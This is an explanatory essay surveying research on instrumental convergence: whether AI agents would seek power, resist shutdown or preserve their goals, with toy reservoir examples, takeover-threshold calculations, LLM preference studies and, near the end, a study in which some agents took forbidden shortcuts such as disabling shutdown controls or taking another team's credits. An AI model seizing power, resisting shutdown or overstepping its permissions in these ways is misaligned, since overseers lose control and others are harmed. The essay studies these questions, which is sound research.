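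Tarsney recovers strict convergence by requiring the larger branch to extend beyond its relabelled copy of the smaller branch in every direction. Some agents only slightly prefer the smaller branch to its copy, and the extra room around the copy is enough to make them choose the larger branch instead. This makes the larger branch more likely to be chosen overall. Convergence still isn't absolute, because other agents care most about an outcome that the smaller branch is better at producing.

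### Survival, information and resources

Tarsney uses these definitions to argue that several of the means Omohundro and Bostrom proposed are useful. An agent that no longer exists can't influence anything, so destruction leaves it with only one gamble. If it could get the same gamble by surviving and doing nothing, surviving gives it every option that destruction does, and usually more.

He calls this a slight idealisation, and it matters in the reservoir case. The operators might take over and restore the wetland if the program shut down, but leave the controls alone if it stayed on and did nothing. Shutting down would then lead to an outcome that the program couldn't get by staying on, and a program that valued the wetland might choose it.

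Free information also expands an agent's options, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. In the first section, plan B had an expected yield of 114 units when there was a 20% chance that the drained ground would leak. Suppose a free test reveals in advance whether the ground will leak. The program can then choose plan A if it will and plan B if it won't, for an expected yield of 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 130 = 124 units, 10 more than without the test. A program that cares only about keeping the wetland chooses plan A whatever the test shows, so the test neither helps nor harms it.

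In 1966, the mathematician I. J. Good proved the general theorem on free information mentioned earlier in the discussion of the off-switch game. Tarsney applies the same reasoning to some kinds of self-improvement, because an agent that reasons better can learn more from the evidence it already has.

Resources such as money, energy and computing power are a less clear case. They are useful under most utility functions if they make an agent better at achieving whatever goal it might have, but Tarsney says that treating them this way takes considerable idealisation. A second turbine would help a program whose goal was energy but not one whose goal was ducks.

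His results don't cover an agent's reasons to protect its utility function, because he assumes that agents are certain their utilities won't change.

### Why no ranking covers every choice

All of Tarsney's definitions leave some pairs of branches unranked. He proves that this is unavoidable, because no ranking of every possible pair can be weakly convergent and also strictly convergent wherever it puts one branch above another.

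His proof uses a choice between two kinds of influence, which we can illustrate with a lottery. Suppose the valley's council will choose one of four projects by drawing a ticket, with one ticket per project. The program can either remove one project from the draw or add two tickets for a project it prefers. An easy-to-please program gives three projects a utility of 1 and the other 0. A hard-to-please program gives one project a utility of 1 and the others 0.

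| What the program can do | Expected utility if easy to please | Expected utility if hard to please |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Remove one project | 1 | 0.33 |
| Add two tickets for one project | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Choose the project itself | 1 | 1 |

The easy-to-please program prefers to remove the project it dislikes, while the hard-to-please program prefers the extra tickets. Both kinds treat the four projects symmetrically before we know which ones they like. A random agent will almost certainly choose to remove a project if nearly all the utility functions in the distribution are easy to please, and the tickets if nearly all are hard to please. Tarsney's conditions allow both distributions, so no single ranking of the two options is right for both.

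A numerical measure of power doesn't solve the problem. Tarsney considers one that finds, for every possible set of outcomes, the highest probability with which the agent can bring about an outcome in that set, and then averages these probabilities. In the lottery, removing a project and adding tickets both score about 0.65. Going by these scores, a random agent would be equally likely to choose either, which is false for both distributions.

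We could rank the two options if we knew more about how the agent got its goals. An agent that finds most outcomes acceptable mainly wants to prevent a few bad ones, while an agent that finds most outcomes unacceptable wants to make a few good ones more likely. If we know only that an agent wants power, we can't predict which option it will choose.

### When nearly absolute power is within reach

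The last row of the table is an example of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximiser can do better, whatever it wants. Tarsney considers such power an idealisation, but an agent that could bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty would do almost as well. He therefore thinks convergence is a better guide to agents' behaviour when they have a good chance of getting such power.

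The chance of success an agent needs before it tries to take control still depends on its goals. Suppose the program has no influence over the council's lottery but can try to take control of it, and a failed attempt has a utility of 0. The easy-to-please program expects a utility of 0.75 if it doesn't try, so it tries only if its chance of success is above 75%. The hard-to-please program expects only 0.25, so it tries at any chance above 25%.

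Taking control in this way would remove the council's power, but more power for one agent doesn't always mean less for another. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that each would accept whatever toppings any other suggested. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the order. If the friends wanted different toppings and refused to give way, one of them could get their choice only if the others couldn't prevent it.

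Today, even the most powerful people are far from having absolute power. Seeking more is risky and rules out other things they might want, such as a quiet private life. Tarsney thinks that if future AI agents live in a similar world, instrumental convergence may be of relatively little use for predicting what they will do.

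## What instrumental convergence predicts about a particular agent

The theorems in the previous section describe agents whose utility functions are drawn at random, but the residents of the valley face one program, whose goals came from one training process. Control of the valley might be useful for most goals, yet this program might never try to get it. The program might also gather resources without seriously harming anyone.

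### From a useful means to a catastrophe

Thorstad finds two claims in Bostrom's statement of the instrumental convergence thesis, and adds a third:

- Goal Realization: certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its power in an existential catastrophe.

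Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He pursues money in a milder way, since he hopes to receive his salary every month. Few people go as far as robbing banks, and fewer still try to rule the world, partly because most people don't find the prospect appealing.

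Thorstad uses these distinctions to test an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith argues that by 2070 people will be able to afford to build powerful AI agents and will have strong incentives to do so. In his argument, agents with the intended goals will be much harder to build than misaligned agents that still look attractive to deploy. Some misaligned agents will then seek power over people until humanity has lost all of its power, which will be an existential catastrophe. Writers usually defend the steps about misalignment and power-seeking by appealing to instrumental convergence. Thorstad argues that this defense requires Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and that most of the writers' arguments support only the weaker claims.

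Tarsney defends the claim that power is a convergent goal, but agrees that the argument for catastrophe needs two more premises. The first is that it is hard to know, before deploying an agent, whether training has removed its tendency to seek power. The second is that a superhuman agent with that tendency is dangerous, because of what it does to get power, what it does with that power, or because people lose theirs.

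### When an agent would choose to seize power

An expected-utility maximiser compares seizing power with the best plan that people would permit. Let B be the utility of that permitted plan, W the utility of seizing power successfully, F the utility of trying and failing, and p the agent's estimate of its chance of success. Let k be the number of points it loses for using means it dislikes. It tries to seize power if

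pW + (1 − p)F − k > B.

Suppose two programs both have the final goal of producing energy. Each can follow plan A for 100 units or try to take over every dam in the region, which yields 400 units if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The energy program cares about nothing else. The scrupulous program also loses 150 points if it tries to take something without permission. The chance of success each program needs before it tries depends on the situation:

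| Situation | Energy program | Scrupulous program |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 25% | 62.5% |
| The permitted plan yields 200 units | 50% | 87.5% |
| Failure still leaves 60 units | 11.8% | 55.9% |
| The scrupulous program's penalty is 300 | 25% | Never tries |
| Success yields 4,000 units | 2.5% | 6.25% |

Both programs would produce more energy if they had the dams, so Goal Realization is true of both. But if an attempt to take the dams has a 50% chance of success, only the energy program makes it. Over three years, both would build the second turbine, which harms nobody, so both pursue resources the way Thorstad pursues a salary.

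*Instrumental Divergence* (2024), by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, examines what a superintelligent agent would do if we knew nothing about its desires. In an earlier draft, Gallow argues that we can't work out an agent's costs from its intelligence alone, because a cost is something the agent doesn't want. He is replying to the argument that a superintelligence would be more willing to seize power because doing so would cost it less. Greater intelligence may well raise the probability that the agent succeeds, but it doesn't automatically lower the cost. Gallow also imagines an agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, so gathering resources first would just delay what it wants.

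### What it means for an act to promote a goal

Bostrom's argument is about an agent's reasons as well as its choices. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024) sets it out in three steps. First, an agent has an instrumental reason to do something exactly when doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. Second, acquiring extreme amounts of physical resources promotes almost any goal. Therefore, almost any superintelligent agent has a reason to acquire them.

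Sharadin accepts the first step and points out that the second depends on what it means to "promote" a goal. You have an instrumental reason to put up an umbrella if doing so will help you stay dry, but not if the umbrella is full of holes or you want to get wet. He considers two kinds of philosophical account of promotion, one based on probability and the other on how well an act fits a goal. He argues that neither supports the second step and that accepting either weakens the case for worrying.

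The reservoir example shows one reason why the meaning of "promotion" matters. When the crew could do only one job, building the turbine gained 6 units and dredging gained 12. Building the turbine therefore promoted the goal compared with doing nothing, but not compared with dredging. A theory of promotion has to specify which comparison counts. Even if the program has some reason to build the turbine, it may have a stronger reason to do something else.

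Sharadin's objection has less force against Tarsney's version of instrumental convergence, which compares the expected utilities of an agent's options and doesn't use the idea of promotion. The objection still shows that "the agent has a reason to acquire resources" is a weaker claim than "the agent will acquire them".

Sharadin also notes that philosophers have often used the same kind of argument to reach hopeful conclusions. On one reading of Immanuel Kant, people have reason to help others because, whatever their goals, they will sometimes need help themselves. John Rawls argued that people with different ideas of a good life would all want certain basic goods, and would therefore have reason to agree on fair rules for sharing them. These arguments, like the argument about trade, depend on agents needing one another. Bostrom replies that a powerful machine might cooperate only until it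 expected to do better by destroying humanity.

### How bad an agent's goals would have to be

Catastrophic Goal Pursuit would be easier to defend if misaligned agents were both common and likely to seize power. Thorstad thinks the word "misaligned" is too broad for this defense to work. An agent that put slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but there is no obvious reason to fear it.

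He describes two more serious kinds of misalignment. In "catastrophic underweighting", an agent gives far too little disvalue to people losing power. In "rapid swamping", an agent gives it some disvalue, but could achieve enough of another goal to outweigh it. The energy program is an example of underweighting because it gives no weight to what people lose. The scrupulous program, with its penalty of 300 points, shows how swamping can happen. It never tries to take the dams if they would yield 400 units, but if they would yield 4,000, it tries whenever its chance of success is above 10%.

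A small error could become dangerous if an agent's utility kept rising with the amount of tea, but it would probably stay harmless if that utility levelled off after everyone had had a few cups.

Thorstad accepts that training can produce the wrong goals. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for leaving few tomato plants visibly dry, and it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. In another, an agent learned to open chests with keys, then collected keys and ignored the chests when it was in a place with many keys. A third agent learned to chop down trees quickly where they were plentiful, then destroyed the forest in new environments.

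He argues that these errors are far too small to support Catastrophic Goal Pursuit and that many depend on very simple systems. He expects more capable systems with broader training to make fewer such mistakes, and points to language models' understanding of instructions. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the key collector as a small version of a machine that takes over the world. But systems this simple are also weak evidence that a capable agent would be safe, because they never had a chance to seize power.

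### What the theorem about shutdown leaves open

Turner and colleagues proved that most reward functions favour staying on when staying on leads to more lasting outcomes than shutting down does. Thorstad objects that this is not yet a claim about seizing power. In Carlsmith's argument, resistance to shutdown is mainly a reply to the claim that we could switch off a machine that tried to take over, and it doesn't show that the machine would try.

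Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents that care about the distant future tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad considers two arguments for this. The first is that an agent would take resources to keep its options open. But removing people could also close options, since the agent would have fewer others to interact with, and it might not value options enough to cause a catastrophe to preserve them. The second is that the agent seeks power. But "power" in the theorem means being well placed to achieve one's goals, and an agent could want that in order to benefit humanity or save the whales.

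The theorem still describes a smaller problem, which is that an agent can have reason to resist its operators even if it isn't trying to take over, just as the reservoir program would use energy to avoid being switched off during plan A.

Thorstad next objects that designers might be able to avoid the problem by replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland could move between any two of its states but could never leave. If Dreamland were large enough, the theorem would imply that most reward functions favoured going there.

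In the simple count, the program preferred to stay on with probability 3/4 because staying on offered three outcomes and shutting down offered one. Suppose it could choose from 97 ways of being switched off, each with a different pattern of blinking lights. If we drew a separate utility for each, the probability would fall to 3/100.

A defender of the theorem could reply that a sophisticated agent would recognize these states as nearly the same and value them nearly equally. Thorstad finds this reply plausible, but thinks it undermines the original argument. If the agent values 97 blinking patterns nearly equally, they don't give it 97 separate chances of a good outcome, so we can't predict what it will do just by counting states. The defender might answer that the differences between energy, ducks and building land usually matter to an agent's goals, while the differences between blinking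 patterns don't. That seems right, but it relies on information about the agent's likely goals, which counting states was supposed to make unnecessary.

Thorstad's last objection is that rearranging an agent's values tells us little about what the agent will do. He imagines meeting an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. There are 24 ways to assign these four values to the four acts, and a crime has the highest value in 18 of them, the same three-quarters majority as in the reservoir count. Adding more possible crimes would increase the majority without making Thorstad any more likely to commit one.

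The number of arrangements would matter if he could easily have ended up with any of the others. He thinks his upbringing and his capacity to learn morality make that implausible, and that a superintelligence with imperfect training could also learn that shutting down was better than disempowering humanity. The comparison shows that we can't treat every arrangement as equally likely. But we know a good deal about how people come to dislike robbery, and we would need similar evidence about how training shaped an AI system's values.

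*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) also objects that these models make agents wise enough to defeat humanity but too simple to understand why they shouldn't. Many of the models borrow their picture of an agent from reinforcement learning, which captures only part of human thought. Tarsney's results avoid some of this criticism because they require only that the agent maximise expected utility, however it thinks. But they don't establish whether moral reasons would motivate the agent.

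### Drawing an agent's desires at random

Gallow looks for predictions about an agent that don't require knowing what it wants. He imagines an ideally rational superintelligence called Sia and represents her desires by a function D, where D(W) is how well a possible world W (a complete way things might turn out) satisfies them. He draws D at random under three conditions: every world has the same average score, each score is as likely to be a given amount above the average as below it, and knowing one world's score doesn't help predict another's.

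Sia may also care about how she reaches an outcome, so each world includes both the outcome and the act that led to it. She maximises the expected value of her utility function, D.

Gallow proves that in any one-off choice, random desires are as likely to favour act A over act B as the reverse. So no act can have more than a 50% chance of being Sia's best option. He also proves that if she has n options, each has at least a 1/2^(n−1) chance of being chosen, which is 25% for three and 12.5% for four.

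The options need not all be equally likely, however. Let P_A(W) be the probability of world W when Sia performs act A. If the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of the act's expected utility across her possible desires is

σ × √(Σ P_A(W)²).

This is largest when act A leads to one world for certain. When an act could lead to many worlds, their scores partly cancel out and its expected utility is rarely extreme. Suppose Sia has three options that lead to different numbers of equally likely worlds:

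| Worlds the option could lead to | Standard deviation of its expected utility | Chance that it is best |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1.00σ | 38% |
| Two | 0.71σ | 33% |
| Four | 0.50σ | 29% |

Gallow gives the same three percentages in his illustration. Sia is therefore slightly biased here towards acts that leave less to chance, although the act that leaves the least to chance is also the most likely to be the worst.

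Sia's bias towards keeping later choices can be much stronger. Suppose she is offered one prize a day for ten days. Each day she can take the prize, which ends the game, or wait, but she has to take the last prize if she gets that far. If we draw the ten utilities independently from the same distribution, the first prize is the best with probability 1/10, so she waits on the first day with probability 9/10.

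Gallow warns that preferring to have later choices is different from preferring to survive. He imagines an agent, Sia, who can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. With at most two rounds and independent, normally distributed utilities for all the outcomes, she plays in the first round about 64% of the time. This happens because, in the model, death is as likely as any other outcome to have a high utility for her.

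Sia is also biased towards keeping her present desires. Suppose she could choose either the wetland or the energy if she kept her desires, but would certainly choose the wetland if she changed them. Two of the three possible outcomes then involve keeping her desires, so if all three utilities come from the same distribution, she keeps them with probability 2/3. Gallow doesn't claim that this happens in every decision, and *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* denies that rational agents tend to preserve their goals.

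### Why Gallow doubts that Sia would seek resources

Bostrom's list of convergent means also includes technology, better thinking and resources. Gallow finds no general bias towards these. If Sia improved her own mind, she might leave more to chance, because she can't know what she will choose once she is cleverer. Removing people might make the future more predictable, but their response to the attempt could be very hard to predict. Removing them might also leave her with fewer choices, since other agents force her to make decisions.

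Gallow adds that a bias can make an act more likely even if the act remains unlikely. If you ask people for a number between one and a billion, they are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either. He concludes that the biases give at most weak support to Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default result of building a superintelligence. He would rather have evidence about what future AI systems are likely to want.

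A commenter on the draft objected that Gallow's result about pairs of acts doesn't answer the question about resources. The commenter described an agent that can make small changes to the world immediately, or first develop technology that lets it make larger ones. If we compare any two particular plans, each may be equally likely to be the better one, even though nearly all of the best plans begin by improving technology.

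We can test this with a sluice gate. Suppose the reservoir program has three days to set the gate and can move it one notch a day. It can reach 7 final positions, from three notches down to three notches up. If it spends the first day building a motor, it can move the gate up to ten notches on each of the other two days and reach 41 positions. If we draw a utility at random for each position, every position is equally likely to be the best. The program can reach 34 of the 41 only with the motor, so the probability that it needs the motor to reach the best position is 34/41, or about 83%.

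If the program's utility may also depend on whether it built the motor, we can draw separate utilities for the 41 outcomes with the motor and the 7 without. The program then builds the motor with probability 41/48, or about 85%. So the convergence remains in this case even when utility can depend on the means.

Gallow replied to the commenter that more plans may begin with improving technology, but those plans may also leave more to chance. These two biases work against each other, and he didn't know which was stronger. In the gate example, the program can predict exactly what the motor will do, so only the first bias is present. Gallow's pairwise result therefore doesn't refute convergence towards resources. His stronger point is that we can't tell how often real resources resemble the motor without knowing more about the decisions an agent will face.

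### Where real goals come from

Nobody will choose a real system's utility function at random from all the possible ones. Thorstad objects in the 2024 paper that the theorems ignore what designers do. We want to know what will happen when designers use judgement, but the theorems show at most that they should use it. The claim that good judgement isn't enough needs a separate argument.

Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's goals are drawn at random. Tarsney says he hasn't shown that the goals of real systems will be anything like random. Those goals might be close to human values or include a dislike of seeking power.

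Training can also make an agent more or less likely to seek power than it would be if its goal were drawn at random. In the simple count, the reservoir program preferred to stay on with probability 75%. Suppose training on energy output gives it a 90% chance of a goal that requires staying on, and otherwise leaves its goal to a random draw. It now prefers to stay on with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.75, or 97.5%. If training instead gives it a 90% chance of a goal that accepts shutdown, with the same random draw otherwise, it prefers to stay on with probability 0.1 × 0.75, or 7.5%.

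The assumptions about training account for almost all of the difference between 97.5% and 7.5%. The theorem applies only to the part of the program's goal that training leaves to chance. A developer can therefore rebut a prediction based on the theorem with good evidence about what training does, but not just by pointing out that goals aren't random.

Even a low probability might be worrying. If twenty developers trained such programs separately and each program had an independent 7.5% chance of preferring to stay on, the probability that at least one would do so is about 79%. Similarly, Tarsney argues that we may not need a precise figure for the first superintelligent agent, because a 50% chance that it would tend to seek power would be more than enough to worry about. He thinks it would be more useful to find out how likely an agent is to seek power when it will probably fail and failure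 would be very bad for it. Finding this out would require a realistic account of how the agent gets its goals.

### Managing instrumental goals

In *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, Fourie (2025) argues that designers should expect to manage instrumental goals because they can't remove them like software bugs. He uses Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, which means that something is necessary for achieving a given end. Building a house, for example, requires materials such as bricks and beams. If designers give a system an end, a long time to pursue it and an environment with scarce resources, acquiring resources may become necessary in the same way.

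Fourie thinks other instrumental goals arise by accident, when training, users' requests and the system's surroundings combine in a way that nobody planned. Since designers can't foresee every combination, he suggests limiting what a system can do and choosing ends and environments for which the useful means are acceptable. He also suggests shortening the system's planning horizon, but like discounting, this wouldn't stop the reservoir program from draining the wetland, because the extra energy arrives in the same year.

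Many of the means in this debate aren't strictly necessary. The reservoir program, for example, can produce energy without seizing the region's dams. The scrupulous program has the same final goal and opportunities as the energy program, yet it often chooses plan A. Designers may therefore be able to remove some harmful instrumental goals by making the agent dislike the means, as long as the possible gain doesn't outweigh that dislike.

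## Whether trained AI systems plan from a utility function

The reservoir program maximises expected utility because its designers wrote it to do so. Developers don't write a utility function into a language model. They train it on text, examples and rewards, and its goals, if it has any, come from that training. Some writers argue that any sufficiently capable system will still choose as if it were maximising expected utility. Researchers have also begun to test existing systems.

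### Why exploitation might force agents to maximise

The argument is that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will accept a money pump, a series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off.

Suppose the reservoir program's preferences about the water level are circular. It prefers low to medium, medium to high, and high to low, and it will give up a unit of energy to move to a level it prefers. The water is low. A trader offers to raise it to high for one unit, then to lower it to medium for another, then to lower it to low for a third. The program accepts every offer and loses three units, but the water is back at low, so the trader can repeat the same offers.

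A program that plans ahead can avoid exploitation by this trader if a refusal ends the trading. It predicts that if it reached medium, it would accept the last offer and finish at low. It prefers high to low, so it stops once the water is high. It accepts only the first offer, and gives up one unit for a level it prefers.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, sets a stricter test: the agent must pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance which choices it would face. A different series of offers meets this test. The trader first offers to leave the water low permanently in return for one unit. If the program refuses, the trader offers medium for free. If it refuses again, the trader offers high for free, and after a third refusal the water stays low.

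The program predicts that it would accept high water at the last step. One step earlier, it would therefore be choosing between medium and high, so it would take medium. Refusing to pay now would leave it with medium, and it prefers paying one unit to keep the water low. It therefore pays, although it could have kept the water low for free by refusing every offer.

### Objections to the argument

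Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, divides the argument into three premises and rejects all of them:

- An agent that violates any of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions is open to exploitation.
- AI systems at least as capable as people will not be open to exploitation, because developers will work hard to make them competent.
- Knowing that a system maximises expected utility helps us predict what it will do.

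The first premise fails for continuity, because nobody has found a money pump against agents that violate it. The program with an absolute duty to protect the wetland is one such agent. It gave up all 100 units of energy to lower a small risk slightly, but it got something it valued more, so it didn't suffer a certain loss. Bales describes an agent that would pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some outcome, and would pay the same penny if the risk were 0.01% or less. He sees no strong reason to expect capable machines to avoid this. A system that treats the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad might behave this way. A swindler couldn't easily profit by promising it infinite value for £100, because it would have to check whether some other use of the £100 offered a better chance.

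Completeness is harder to settle. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) objects to a claim common among AI safety researchers, that theorems prove an agent will choose badly unless we can represent it as an expected-utility maximiser. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives the conditions under which we can represent an agent that way, but it doesn't show that other agents lose anything. Money-pump arguments are meant to show this, but the paper points out that they rest on substantive assumptions, which may be false.

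One such assumption is that an agent ignores options it has already turned down. The program with incomplete preferences could avoid its losing swaps by refusing any option worse than one it had given up. Thornley points out that this rule never makes an agent act against a preference.

Critics reply that an agent following this rule will come to look as if its preferences had been complete all along. Bales cares only about predicting behaviour, and he suspects that the money pump for completeness works for that purpose. But the complete preferences the agent appears to have depend partly on the order of the offers, so an observer who didn't know the order couldn't have predicted them.

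Bales disputes the second premise by pointing out that organisations can be open to exploitation and still do well. Suppose three company directors vote on the water level. Alice ranks the levels low, medium, high. Bob ranks them medium, high, low, and Carol ranks them high, low, medium. By two votes to one, the board prefers low to medium, medium to high, and high to low, which is the same circle of preferences that ruined the program. Many boards decide by majority vote even though companies compete fiercely. Either these circles do little harm in practice or voting has benefits that outweigh the harm.

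A money pump also needs a trader who knows the agent's preferences and controls something it wants. Such a trader could usually lie to the agent or threaten it instead, and satisfying the four conditions doesn't protect against that. Avoiding every money pump takes effort that developers could put into other skills, and if a system describes the world in enough detail, exact maximisation needs more computation than the system has. A program with circular preferences might not prefer a successor without circular preferences. If the successor preferred low to high, it would pay to lower the water, which the original program considers a change for the worse.

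Bales therefore defends only the weaker claim that competition and development will push AI systems towards expected-utility maximisation, mainly in situations that they often meet and in which somebody is likely to exploit them. That seems right, but it doesn't tell us what a system will do, because, as Shah showed, any behaviour maximises some utility function over histories. We need evidence about which utility functions, if any, describe real systems.

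### The preferences that language models report

Mazeika and colleagues looked for utility functions in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each model two outcomes at a time and made it answer "A" or "B", then repeated the question with the order reversed.

A model doesn't always give the same answer to the same question, so the researchers treated each outcome's utility as a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

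P(x over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x has a mean of 2, y has a mean of 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time. The researchers found the means and standard deviations that best fitted each model's answers. If they fit well, the model's answers are close to what a single utility function would produce.

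A utility function fitted larger models' answers better. Larger models were also less likely to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular in this way. When the researchers included gambles among the outcomes, larger models' utilities for the gambles came closer to the average utility of the prizes. The researchers then asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

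The researchers found some of the utilities disturbing. To compare lives in different countries, they fitted a curve to each model's utility for saving N people from country X:

U_X(N) = a_X ln N + b_X.

The researchers then worked out how many lives from one country had the same utility as one life from another. By this measure, GPT-4o's answers implied trading about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and they ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Larger models also gave lower utility to futures in which their own strong preferences had been reversed, which resembles the argument that agents protect their goals. But most larger models gave low utility to outcomes in which they had coercive power, and the researchers say that these answers don't show models actively resisting changes to their values.

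Small changes in the fitted curves produce large changes in the exchange rates. If a is 1 for both countries and b is 2.3 higher for Japan, the exchange rate is e^2.3, or about ten to one. Halving the difference in b lowers the rate to about three to one.

The wording of the question also affects the answers. A critic who repeated some of the experiments noted that a choice between "one person is saved" and "five people are saved" leaves unclear what happens to the others. When told that the people not chosen would die, GPT-4o showed much weaker preferences between nations and religions. The researchers replied that they had meant each option as news about the world, not as a choice about whom to sacrifice. This justifies the wording, but it also means that "would trade ten lives for one" describes the answers poorly.

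### How stable the preferences are

If a model's utility function depended only on outcomes, the model would rank them the same way whether it was writing a news article or a school essay. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested this by asking five models to choose between 50 outcomes in a neutral setting, then to make the same choices as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script.

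The broad order of the outcomes stayed the same, but rankings within a subject changed considerably, and the exchange rates between outcomes changed by a median factor of 2.47. Rewording the question or changing the randomness of the model's answers had much smaller effects. The changes were largest for choices about harm, self-preservation and fairness between groups, the choices that safety researchers most want to predict.

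A change of this size could reverse the reservoir program's decision. The program drains the wetland if it values an intact wetland at less than 30 units of energy. If it valued an intact wetland at 20 units when writing a report for engineers, and at 2.47 times as much, or 49.4 units, when writing a newsletter for residents, it would drain the wetland after the report and keep it after the newsletter.

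Someone who believes that models have fixed values could reply that a video script is written in the user's voice, so the model chooses what the user would choose. That may explain some of the change. But the neutral question could also prompt the model to answer in the voice of a helpful assistant, and Trhlik and colleagues found that the neutral setting had its own slant. In a separate test ranking 15 countries on traits such as beauty and democracy, all five models favoured richer countries more in the neutral setting than on average.

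### Whether the preferences affect what models do

A model could have stable preferences that had no effect on its work. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this by offering seven models outcomes that matched the models' stated preferences. They first repeated Mazeika and colleagues' procedure. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94% of the choices held back for testing, so the models' answers were again coherent.

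They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. The outcome came sometimes from the top third of that model's ranking and sometimes from the bottom third. A panel of other language models compared the entries written for the two kinds of outcome without seeing the promises.

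The entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better work, since their entries won 76.8% of the time when the prompt added an appeal to try hard, and 61.2% when it called the model "world-class" rather than "skilled". Models did worse work when the prize would fund something plainly harmful than when the prompt named no prize, winning only 40.5% of the time.

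If the models had been maximising the fitted utilities, they should have done better work for the prizes they preferred, but they did not. They may not have believed the sponsor's promises. However, their work was poor when it would benefit harmful causes, which shows that the promised result could affect them. This may reflect a learned reluctance to help with harmful requests rather than a calculation about consequences.

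Other evidence is mixed. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences matched their advice about donations and the requests they refused, but had little consistent effect on how well they performed tasks. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) distinguishes what models say they prefer from what they choose in actual choices, and cites research that found only moderate coherence in those choices. The fitted utilities therefore describe how models answer a certain type of question and may describe some of their other behaviour, but we can't assume they describe all of it.

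### Planning inside neural networks

To plan as the reservoir program does, a system must have preferences and predict the consequences of its actions. Some neural networks predict these consequences a short way ahead.

In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the neural network in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. In positions with one clearly best line of play, they could read the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy. Interfering with the activity on squares involved in future moves also had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of move. The network was therefore using information about later moves to pick the current one, without running a separate search program.

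In 2025 researchers at Anthropic found that a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet by picking a possible ending and then writing towards it. After a first line ending in "grab it", and before the model began the second line, its internal activity represented the word "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that word, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

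These studies show that a network can choose its current step because of a later one. But the tasks, playing chess and writing a couplet, were short, and someone else set their goals. Neither study shows that a network has a goal of its own that lasts across conversations, or that it would gather resources for such a goal.

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models value means for the sake of ends. They wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting situations that could lead to either of two endings. One starting situation might have a 70% chance of the good ending, and the other a 20% chance. If the good ending is worth 1 and the bad one 0, the starting situations are worth 0.7 and 0.2. Larger models' preferences fit this pattern more closely. The pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones, so the models were responding to what the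 situations would plausibly lead to.

The same researchers also predicted a model's fitted utilities from its internal activity with a simple formula called a linear probe. The predictions were more accurate for larger models. But a network can hold information without using it to decide, and Zhou and Ackerman's results give reason to doubt that models work towards the outcomes they rank highly.

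### Taking forbidden shortcuts

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested behaviour directly by giving language-model agents seven office-like jobs on simulated computer systems with policies, logs and working tools. One job was to keep a cloud service within its budget. Another was to save the progress of a machine-learning run before a cost-control system stopped it. Each job had an approved procedure and a shortcut, such as taking credits from another team without permission or disabling the shutdown controls. The shortcuts weren't in the prompts, so the agents had to find them.

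The researchers ran each of the seven jobs in eight versions, with ten models and three attempts per model, for 1,680 runs. They scored the runs mainly by checking what the agent had changed on the system, so the results didn't depend on how the agent described its own conduct. Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these (66.3%), while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Three of the jobs accounted for 73 of the 86 runs.

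Changing one feature of a job at a time had these effects:

| Change to the job | Change in the shortcut rate |
|---|---|
| Block the approved procedure | +15.7 percentage points |
| Permit the shortcut | +6.2 |
| Make the policy vague | +4.8 |
| Call success critical | 0.0 |
| Add existential language to the critical version | −0.5 |
| Make a permitted shortcut useless | −7.6 |

Blocking the approved procedure raised the number of shortcuts from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. We would expect this increase if agents take the shortcut to finish the job, although most agents still didn't take it.

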